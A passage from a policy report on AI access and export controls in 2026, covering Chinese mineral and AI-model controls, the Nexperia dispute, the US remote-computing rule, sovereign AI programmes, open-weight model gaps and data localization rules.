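| Licences for some graphite, all destinations | December 2023 | In force |
| Licences for antimony, all destinations | September 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use items for American military users | December 2024 | In force |
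| Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets | April 2025 | In force |
| Controls on five more rare earths, foreign-made goods, battery materials and diamonds | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

High prices and the fear of another stoppage have also led to investment in competitors to Chinese suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought 400 million dollars' worth of shares in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for its main product. China Daily's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry banned dual-use exports to ten American organisations on 22 June 2026. The ten include MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, another company building an American supply chain. If those companies need Chinese equipment or materials, the ban could delay the alternative supplies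 that would make China's controls less effective.

That announcement came ten days after the order against Anthropic, but nothing links the two. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) sets it beside the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, which is a more likely cause. China was open about its motives for other measures that summer. In July it listed 14 European organisations after the EU listed 14 Chinese ones (CMS, *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*). In August it tightened controls on drones and drone parts going to the United States, and the ministry described this and other steps as a necessary response to American restrictions on Chinese technology (China Daily, *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs*, 2026).

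### Nexperia: the ten-cent part

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors. These cost a few cents each, and carmakers use hundreds of them in every vehicle. Wingtech had been on a US trade blacklist since December 2024, and the American ownership rule of September 2025 would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia. On 30 September the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of Nexperia's major decisions, saying that it feared the transfer of technology and production to China. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder.

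China responded on 4 October by blocking exports of Nexperia's finished products. Nexperia makes many of its silicon wafers in Hamburg but sends most of them to China, where workers cut them into chips and package them. A plant in Dongguan had supplied about 70 per cent of its shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Rivals make similar parts, but carmakers have to test and approve a new supplier's chips before using them, and most had no more than a few weeks' stock. Honda stopped production at a Mexican factory in late October and cut output in the United States and Canada. It put the cost at about 150 billion yen, roughly a billion dollars.

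The blockade lasted about four weeks. After the Busan meeting China began to exempt civilian customers, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order. China got this result faster than any in the gallium case, and it did so by withholding a product far less advanced than the chips it could not buy.

The court's measures stayed in place, though, and the company has been splitting in two since. The Dutch side stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in October 2025, so the Chinese side looked for wafers elsewhere and had rebuilt much of its supply chain by September 2026. That month a Chinese court froze about $300 million of Nexperia's assets at Wingtech's request (Yicai Global, *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia's China Assets Amid Control Battle*). Nexperia is now suing Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, alleging that they set up a competing supply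 chain (Li 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejects the allegations.

China prevailed in the dispute over exports, but Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese owner, has still not regained control of the company. In November the officials whom the Dutch court had put in charge said they would ask investors about buying a stake in Nexperia. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that they deny planning to divide the company, but that Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations. Wingtech's shares have lost more than 70 per cent of their value this year.

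### Japan and South Korea, 2019

The governments excluded in June 2026 were mostly American allies. Two other American allies, Japan and South Korea, had earlier used export controls against each other. On 4 July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three chemicals: photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits on chips; hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans the silicon; and fluorinated polyimide, which is used in flexible screens. Approval could take up to 90 days. South Korea bought more than 90 per cent of its photoresist and polyimide from Japan, and about 44 per cent of its hydrogen fluoride.

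Japan said that South Korea's export controls were too weak to stop sensitive chemicals from reaching third countries. South Koreans generally thought that Japan was punishing them for an October 2018 court ruling that ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans it had used as forced labour during the Second World War. In August 2019 Japan also took South Korea off its list of trusted export destinations.

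In response, South Korea removed Japan from its own trusted list and complained to the WTO in September. Consumers boycotted Japanese goods, and Japanese beer exports to South Korea fell almost to zero by the autumn. On 22 August South Korea announced that it would end an agreement under which the two countries shared military intelligence, including on North Korean missiles. This alarmed the United States, which relied on both allies and pressed South Korea to reverse the decision. On 22 November, hours before the agreement would have lapsed, South Korea kept it in force and paused the WTO case, and Japan agreed to hold talks on export controls. The threat had led Japan to negotiate, but Japan did not lift the controls, and South Korea revived its complaint in June 2020.

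The Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running. They had some of the chemicals in stock, Japan approved its first photoresist shipment after about a month, and the South Korean government paid for local replacements. The replacements worked better for some chemicals than for others. Korean companies already made less pure hydrogen fluoride and learned to make enough of the purer kind, so imports from Japan dropped from about 67 million dollars in 2018 to about 9 million in 2020, and Japanese producers permanently lost customers. Photoresist for the most advanced chips was much harder to copy, and South Korea kept buying most of it from Japan.

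The dispute ended after a change of government in Seoul. In March 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol proposed that a Korean foundation compensate the victims, without requiring Japanese companies to pay. Within weeks Japan lifted the controls on the three chemicals, and South Korea withdrew its WTO complaint and fully restored the intelligence agreement. By July each country had put the other back on its trusted list, restoring the arrangements of June 2019 after four years.

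Several allies could in principle withhold inputs from the United States, as Japan did from South Korea. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea makes most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan still dominates photoresist. No government is known to have threatened to withhold any of these over the order against Anthropic. Doing so would have stopped production of American AI chips, but the allies would also have lost their most valuable exports. The United States might also have retaliated, since ASML's most advanced machines contain an American-made light source.

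### China's limits on its own AI models

A country that makes frontier models can also withhold them. China began to discuss this soon after the June order. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of 8 July, says that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai over the previous month. ByteDance makes the widely used Doubao models, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the price. Officials discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and more open ones, though possibly for future releases only. They also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security crime and restricting who may invest in AI start-ups. The consultations were still going on two weeks later, according to Trivium China's *China is still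 mulling model controls* (2026).

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It adds 14 banned and 26 restricted technologies. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine.

The AI bans are fairly narrow. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that they cover the core technology of large models trained on important and sensitive national data, and of AI agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The restrictions matter more to foreign customers. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) says that exporters could need permission for models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading abilities.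 The draft rules name no models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that parameter threshold.

The draft's effect on a foreign customer depends on how the customer uses the model. If a German manufacturer uses a very large Qwen model through an API or an app, the draft does not affect it, because the ministry excludes such access. If Alibaba installs the model in the manufacturer's own data centre in Stuttgart, Alibaba may need a licence. If Alibaba runs the model for the manufacturer in an overseas data centre that Alibaba owns, it can use simpler procedures. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* sets out these distinctions. In practice they steer foreigners towards models that run on a Chinese company's computers, which the company could switch off, as Anthropic did.

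The draft's treatment of open-weight models is less clear. It excludes technology that is already public, so nobody would need permission to keep using weights that a developer has released. But a new model is not public until the developer publishes it, so the exclusion may not cover its first release. The ministry said that exports involving open-source AI could qualify for easier treatment such as automatic licensing, which implies that at least some of them would need a licence. American rules exempt published models. How officials treat the first release of a very large model will matter a great deal to countries that see Chinese open models as insurance against an American cut-off.

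As far as public reporting shows, the draft was not yet final in early December 2026. The ministries took comments until 15 November. They published their last such draft in January 2025 and adopted it that July, adding technologies for making battery materials and extracting gallium. On a similar schedule, the new draft might not become final before the middle of 2027. Even so, since 16 October companies have had to register any transfer of the listed technologies to foreigners, including deals they had begun but not completed.

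#### Retaliation, imitation or security policy?

Some evidence points to retaliation. The talks began within weeks of the order against Anthropic. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the draft could be seen as a response to Western demands for control over key technologies. China has also used the catalogue this way before. It added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue in August 2020, while Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business, and later said that a sale would need its approval.

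The design of the draft suggests that it was not retaliation. It does not restrict the cheap API access that American start-ups use, which is where a government that wanted to punish the United States would start. The rules apply to every country, and nearly half of the listed technologies are unrelated to AI. The ministry called the revision routine and said that it targeted nobody. That statement would be weak evidence on its own, but it is more credible because the same ministry had openly named the United States as the target of countermeasures in August.

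China had also started to keep AI in the country before June. In April it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. In May legal experts at a roundtable proposed that the most sensitive frontier models should never be released publicly or should be kept in China, and a journal of China's supreme court published a summary.

The draft looks more like a borrowed idea than retaliation. Like the American control on model weights that BIS removed in November, it restricts the transfer of large closed models, uses a numerical threshold and leaves hosted access unrestricted. It also lists AI that finds software vulnerabilities or writes malicious code, the abilities that worried American officials in June. The most likely explanation is that China wants to keep its best technology and has similar fears about misuse, and that the American order made the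 policy more urgent. The draft could still serve as retaliation later. Once exporters need a licence, officials can refuse licences for exports to customers from one country without changing the rules.

### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

The United States continued to restrict computing power. Chip controls stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips, so many rent time on them in other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls this a "path of least resistance" around the controls. BIS has long advised that remote use is not an export, which made the practice hard to stop, so the rule that took effect on 19 November regulates the chips in the data centre instead of the customer's access.

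Anyone who ships advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies worldwide, and also when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800:

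12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A cluster of 760 H100s is very small for training a frontier model. Running continuously at full speed, it would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the abandoned control on model weights. Because companies can link several sites, BIS counts data centres as one if they share their work over a network. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected data centres, which would be enough to run many existing models but poorly suited to training a new one.

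BIS added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its licence requirement for advanced chips because Lutnick considered the risk of diversion there higher than normal (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). None of the five is under a US arms embargo. A Malaysian company with no Chinese customers now needs a licence that a US-owned competitor in Malaysia does not. Some of the five could in theory retaliate with export controls of their own. Brazil mines about nine-tenths of the world's niobium, which is used to strengthen steel, and Malaysia packages and tests roughly an eighth of the world's chips.

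China objected at once, although the rule applies to chips outside its territory. On 17 November its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said that China "will take countermeasures" if the United States insisted on going its own way (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026), but did not say what these would be. The warning came days before Xi and Trump were due to meet (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026).

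China could have carried out the threat simply by letting its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony end on 27 November. Instead, the ministry extended the suspension on 24 November, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports. A Chinese trade researcher told the newspaper that this showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". But the extension lasts only two months, and the suspension of the October 2025 controls ends even sooner. Both end before 17 February 2027, the deadline for data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale to get an American licence.

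## Domestic substitutes

Most countries have nothing like China's rare earths to withhold, but their governments can still prepare for a cut-off by making sure users have another model. A government can train its own frontier model, adapt an open-weight one, buy access from a third country, or keep using the best foreign model with a fallback ready. Politicians call many of these efforts "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country develops or controls itself.

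### What each choice needs

Training a frontier model costs the most. The American control on model weights that BIS dropped in November started at 10^26 operations, a low threshold for a frontier model in 2026. A real training run gets perhaps 40 per cent of an Nvidia H100 chip's full speed of about 990 trillion operations a second:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 990 trillion × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

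At 2 dollars per chip per hour, the training run costs about 140 million dollars. Finishing it in 90 days would take a government roughly 32,000 chips, and a run ten times larger would need ten times the money and chips. Experiments, failed runs and researchers' pay usually cost more than the final run. Serving a popular model costs even more, which is partly why Anthropic rents computing power from xAI for 1.25 billion dollars a month. A country without an experienced team would probably also need a year or more, by which time the leading companies will have released better models.

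Adapting an open-weight model is far cheaper. The strongest one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the South Korean news site Wikitree (송, 2026). If each parameter takes up half a byte, the file is about 1,400 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so ten chips can only just store the model, and sixteen leave room for the text it processes. Two eight-chip servers together cost somewhat under a million dollars and could serve a ministry, but not a whole country.

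Engineers can train a downloaded open-weight model further on national law or a small language, and have it working within weeks or months. The country can then keep running its copy whatever Washington or Beijing decides, but it still depends on somebody publishing the next model. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, although the model exceeds the size at which China's draft export rules could require a licence.

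Countries with very little computing power can use smaller models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier's performance within a year.

Buying from a third country takes only days if the customer's software already works with the new provider. It can also save money. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that K3.1 Pro costs 2 dollars per million input tokens and 10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. (A token is a piece of text, usually shorter than a word.) But the customer then depends on a different foreign government. After the June order, Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). That would protect it against a dispute between Washington and Anthropic, but not against an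 order covering every American company. The French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere are outside Washington's direct control, but their models are less capable.

Users with a fallback keep using the best model they can get and prepare a second one. Their engineers write software that works with both and test it regularly, because instructions that work well on one model often need changes on another. In *第一时间解读:Anthropic Claude Fable 5与Mythos 5模型暂停服务*, the Gartner analysts Zhao, Chen and Yu (2026) advised Chinese companies in July to build systems that do not depend on a single model.

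A fallback model hosted by another organisation might run out of capacity when everyone needs it. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions in July because demand for its Kimi K3 model had nearly used up its capacity. Organisations that cannot wait would have to reserve capacity in advance or run the fallback themselves.

### How far behind the substitutes are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro had the highest open-weight score, 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led all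 models with 368.

K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, but a gap measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. The gap at release has not steadily shrunk. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Open models have improved enormously in that time, but so have closed ones.

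Other measurements give slightly longer gaps. Epoch AI found in May that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used tests by the evaluator METR, which measures the length of task a model can complete in half its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one could, a lead of about 0.8 of a doubling. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so the open models were about 4.4 months behind.

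Public tests may overstate the performance of open models. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison based on 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers train on the public questions, deliberately or by accident. A government choosing a substitute would therefore benefit from testing it on its own unpublished tasks.

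The gap is wider in cybersecurity, the ability that led to the June order. In October Epoch AI put it at 6 to 7 months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had reported a gap of 4 to 7 months for slightly older open models and 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so the October figure does not mean the gap has grown again.

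Half a year can be a long time in defence, but open models can already do serious work. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly 1,000 dollars each.

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models has undercut the case for limiting access. That goes too far if it means that open models are as good as closed ones. CAISI judged the earlier GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at hacking.

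### What a substitute costs compared with a cut-off

Suppose a country's users get the same value from the best American model every day. If Washington cuts them off for 18 days once a year, as in June, and older American models and rival ones can replace only half of that value, they lose 18 × 0.5 = 9 days of value a year. If they instead use a domestic model that provides 5 per cent less value all year, they lose 365 × 0.05 ≈ 18 days of value, twice as much, even before counting the cost of building the model.

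Keeping the American model and adding a tested fallback does better than either option. If the fallback cuts users' loss during the cut-off from half of the value to a tenth, they lose 1.8 days of value instead of 9. The fallback is worth having if it costs less than the roughly 7 days it saves, which is about 2 per cent of the year's value.

The table shows the yearly loss, in days of value, for cut-offs of different lengths. It leaves out the cost of preparing the fallback and of building the domestic model.

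| Days cut off in the year | No preparation | Fallback | Domestic model used all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 18 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| 90 | 45 | 9 | 18 |
| 365 | 183 | 37 | 18 |

On these assumptions, the domestic model is better than no preparation if users are cut off for more than about 37 days a year. It is better than the fallback only if they are cut off for about half the year.

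The assumptions are rough. Washington has done this once, and if it happened only every fourth year, the fallback would save about 2 days a year instead of 7. The 5 per cent is also a guess. K3.1 Pro scores about 8 per cent below Fable 5.2 on Raschka's index, but the score doesn't measure a model's value to its users. A company that translates invoices may lose nothing by using the cheaper model, while one that looks for software flaws may lose a lot.

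A longer cut-off would favour domestic models more than the table suggests if the fallback stayed the same while the frontier moved on, and less if users got better at working with the fallback. During a very long cut-off, users would switch to the best model available. A government could also start building its own model then, though it would have to wait for the result.

A cut-off aimed at one country would do more damage per day, because foreign competitors would keep their access. If a consultancy in Toronto loses clients to one in Chicago, they may not come back when access returns on the nineteenth day. If lost clients add another half day's value for each day of the cut-off, the total cost doubles to 18 days' value, the same as the cost of the domestic model. The cut-off could also last longer, since no American customers would be pressing for its end. An order against every American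 model would do still more damage and disable any American fallback. A country worried about such an order needs a fallback from elsewhere, or an open-weight model on its own computers.

The averages also don't show rare disasters. If attackers shut down a power grid during the 18 days, the loss could exceed many years' savings. It may make sense for a government to fund a secure substitute for the grid operator's use and leave everyone else with a cheap fallback.

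### The company cut-offs of 2024 and 2025

China has the longest record of substitution, because American AI companies have never officially served it. In June 2024 OpenAI wrote to developers there that from 9 July it would block API requests from unsupported places, including mainland China and Hong Kong. Until then it had enforced its limits lightly, according to *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models, Music Industry Sues AI Startups*, and many Chinese firms had built products on its models.

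Chinese providers began courting these customers within days. Dong (2024) reported that Baidu offered them extra tokens to match their OpenAI usage, Alibaba's cloud business offered 22 million free tokens, and the start-up Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, offered 150 million. Nearly ten other developers followed Alibaba with discounts or help switching providers, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*.

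These offers show that alternatives existed, but not how many customers switched or how satisfied they were. The block probably gave the Chinese companies some customers, but their industry already existed. China had approved 117 models for public release by March 2024, and their developers were in a price war before OpenAI sent its emails.

In September 2025, Anthropic adopted an ownership rule that barred Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it said that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude for distillation. Anthropic put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. Within hours of the announcement, Zhipu released a kit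 for moving from Claude to its own GLM-4.5 model and offered 20 million free tokens.

Many customers kept using Claude anyway. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* reports that ByteDance and Ant Financial got around the ban through cloud services, subsidiaries in Singapore or VPNs, which hide a user's location. Both companies could have used a Chinese model openly and more cheaply, and ByteDance makes one, but they evidently thought Claude was enough better to be worth the trouble, at least for programming. The ownership rule helped Zhipu find customers, but Chinese models had not fully replaced Claude by the summer of 2026.

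### Demand for Chinese models after June 2026

The order against Anthropic helped Chinese AI companies market their models. Zhipu's shares rose more than 30 per cent in Hong Kong on the first trading day after the order. The company had just released GLM-5.2, and wrote on social media that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment", as Gordon reports.

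Usage of Chinese models also rose. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports figures from OpenRouter, a service used mostly by engineers to switch between hundreds of models. In the last week of June, its users sent 25 trillion tokens through Chinese models, more than double the number at the end of May and 78 per cent more than through American models. At the start of the year, Chinese models handled less than half as many tokens as American ones.

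The timing suggests that the order helped, but price is at least as good an explanation. Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter several times since February. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said that cheaper Chinese models and other steps had cut the company's AI spending nearly in half. Lindy, an American start-up, also moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to save money, according to *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026). Both companies are American and could expect Washington to want to restore their access before that of foreign customers.

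OpenRouter's users switch models far more easily than a bank or a hospital does. Token counts also exaggerate the commercial shift, because the leading Chinese models cost about a twentieth as much as Anthropic's newest, according to KrASIA. At that ratio, 25 trillion tokens from the Chinese models would bring in as much money as 1.25 trillion from Anthropic's.

The order may harm the American companies more over time than it did in June. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that allies will not adopt American models if Washington keeps restricting access without warning. That would affect contracts that governments have yet to sign, which the June data do not cover.

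### The European sovereignty plan

The European Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order against Anthropic, so it was not a response to that order. The package consists of two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, plus a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap for energy. In the Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe could not depend on others for the technology behind its hospitals and energy grids.

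Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists 120 billion euros for semiconductors, 200 billion for data centres by 2036, and 100 billion for cloud computing, AI and "gigafactories" (very large sites for training AI). Most of these figures are targets for money that the Commission hopes to attract, much of it from private investors. Spread over ten years, the 100 billion would come to 10 billion euros a year for all three purposes, less than the 15 billion dollars a year that Anthropic has agreed to pay one supplier for rented computing power.

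The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to support research on frontier AI. It also defines four levels of independence for cloud and AI services used by public bodies, as Digital Watch's *The EU's Tech Sovereignty Package and the future of European digital power* explains. The lowest requires providers to keep data in the EU, as data localization laws do. The third requires providers to be under European ownership and control, with some exceptions, and the fourth allows no interference from outside the EU. Each public body would choose a level after assessing its own risks. An American model in a Frankfurt data centre could meet the first level and still be shut off by an order from Washington, so only the upper levels would protect against losing access.

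Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion doubt that public bodies will use those upper levels much. In Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), they argue that the legal conditions leave out many public-sector activities and that the act is "likely to preserve the status quo". Some outside suppliers, however, call the act discriminatory, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

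On 18 November the act was still a proposal. The first European Chips Act took about two years from proposal to adoption, and on a similar schedule this one would become law in mid-2028. The amount of money mobilised is also a poor measure of independence. The first Chips Act has mobilised more than 52 billion euros, yet the EU still depends on other countries to make its most advanced chips.

### National programmes

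South Korea has gone furthest in trying to build a national model. In August 2025 its government chose five teams to compete for computing power and other support, under a programme worth about 530 billion won, then roughly 390 million dollars. The aim was to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 the government dropped the internet company Naver from the competition, partly because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Other teams have released working models, but none has reached the frontier. Four days after the June order, Sung Kim, founder of Upstage, a start-up still in the competition, called AI a "strategic national asset". When Japan restricted chemical exports in 2019, South Korea replaced the less demanding chemicals within about a year, but frontier models keep improving while others try to match them.

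Japan has subsidised computing power for its AI developers since 2024, and in late 2025 Japanese newspapers reported a plan to spend about 1 trillion yen over five years on a large domestic model. So far Japanese developers have mainly produced models that are good at Japanese. In June the government still looked to American companies for defence against hackers.

India's government approved a programme of about 1.25 billion dollars in 2024, much of it for renting chips to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. One beneficiary, Sarvam, released open-weight models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in March 2026 (Raschka 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). The models are a real achievement, especially for Indian languages, which foreign developers have often neglected. But K3.1 Pro is about 27 times as large as Sarvam's larger model, which gives some idea of the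 difference in resources.

In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla. The model has at most 70 billion parameters, so it cannot replace a frontier model, but it is useful for research and public services.

The UK has put more money into computers and companies than into a national model. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol cost 225 million pounds and contains about 5,400 Nvidia chips. The government has also promised up to 500 million pounds for a Sovereign AI Unit, enough to pay for little more than two weeks of Anthropic's contract with xAI. The most capable models with British roots come from Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company that decides who may use them.

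The Gulf states are rich but short of engineers. In September 2025 the United Arab Emirates presented K2 Think, a reasoning model built on a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Adapting an existing model is a quick way to get a useful one, but the country has trained others from scratch too. It is also building one of the world's largest AI data-centre campuses with American partners. In November 2025 the US government let G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, on condition that they met American security requirements.

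Most of this spending was planned before June 2026, so it is evidence of a general fear of dependence. None of the programmes has yet produced a model that could replace Fable or Mythos.

### Do restrictions speed up rivals?

Critics argue that restrictions help other countries learn to do without American technology, because domestic companies gain customers and governments become more willing to subsidise them. Supporters of export controls answer that a rival cannot build frontier models without enough computing power. Both arguments can be right, because the effect depends on what is restricted. When a country loses access to a foreign chatbot, local developers gain customers and lose little that they need to build a model. Losing foreign chips also brings customers to local chipmakers, but it deprives local AI developers of their main tool.

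Cutting Chinese companies off from Claude may slow them down a little by making distillation harder. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack on it. The same cut-off would not slow an ally that was not copying the model.

Chinese chipmakers have grown under the American controls. In 2025 Chinese companies supplied about two-fifths of the AI accelerator cards sold in China, according to IDC figures reported by Reuters. The food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese-made processors. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the model matched OpenAI and Anthropic models from February. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told the magazine that this "would have been inconceivable in October 2022", when the controls began. China had been subsidising chips for years before that, but the controls gave its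 AI companies a reason to buy Chinese chips.

Chinese developers are also short of computing power. Zhipu, which lacks enough chips, raised the price of its coding service by more than 30 per cent in February because of rising demand, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*. It has since considered designing its own chip, and Liu and Osawa, in *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip*, attribute the shortage partly to American export controls. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's AI chips that year had about 5 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and that the share would fall to about 2 per cent by 2027.

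So far the controls seem to have limited the number of customers Chinese companies can serve more than the quality of their models. A gap of about three months is small after four years of restrictions, but rented chips abroad, smuggling and distillation have all helped keep it small, and nobody knows how close the Chinese companies would be with unlimited access to Nvidia's best products. Nathan Lambert argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, that the long-term path of open models is "more of an economics question rather than an ability one". If he is right, a developer that cannot serve enough paying customers will eventually struggle to pay for its next model, and chip controls will matter more over time.

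Other countries' substitutes mostly run on American chips. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 of them, the Swiss and British supercomputers use them, and the Gulf companies need licences to import them. BIS's November rule put Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries under a licence requirement because of what others might do with the chips, which suggests that good relations with Washington don't guarantee supply. But a country that already has the chips can keep running its models for years even if the US later cuts off supply, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to its hosted models in an evening.

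## Data localization

Data localization is a legal duty to store or process data inside a country, and governments have mostly used it to keep data away from other states or within their own reach. A similar proposal from Austria would use location to protect access to AI models as well. On 28 June 2026, while Austrians still had no access to Anthropic's two newest models, their government urged the EU to consider hosting the company in Europe, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026).

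### From a local copy to a sovereign cloud

The lightest rules require a company to keep a copy of certain data in the country but let it send the data abroad. OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) gives the example of Sweden, where companies have to keep their accounts in the country for seven years. Stricter rules require local storage and processing and let data leave only under set conditions. Australian electronic health records, for instance, have to stay in Australia, but patients and registered doctors can open them from abroad.

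The strictest rules ban data transfers abroad or allow them only case by case. A 2019 Indonesian regulation requires companies to manage, process and store data in Indonesia unless officials decide that the necessary storage technology isn't available there.

Some governments regulate access to data instead of where it is stored. New Zealand lets companies keep business records abroad if they meet its conditions on integrity and access. Rules like this have spread in recent years, mostly among rich countries, according to the Hinrich Foundation, which studies trade policy.

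A "sovereign cloud" rule also covers who controls the provider. In France, companies that handle sensitive government data need a SecNumCloud certificate, which requires them to be at least 61 per cent EU-owned and immune from non-EU laws. *The Global Battle for Data Control* (Geist, 2026) describes a similar Canadian proposal for federal cloud purchases. It would keep the data in Canada and exclude any provider that a foreign law could force to hand it over without Canada's written consent.

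### Why location is only part of the problem

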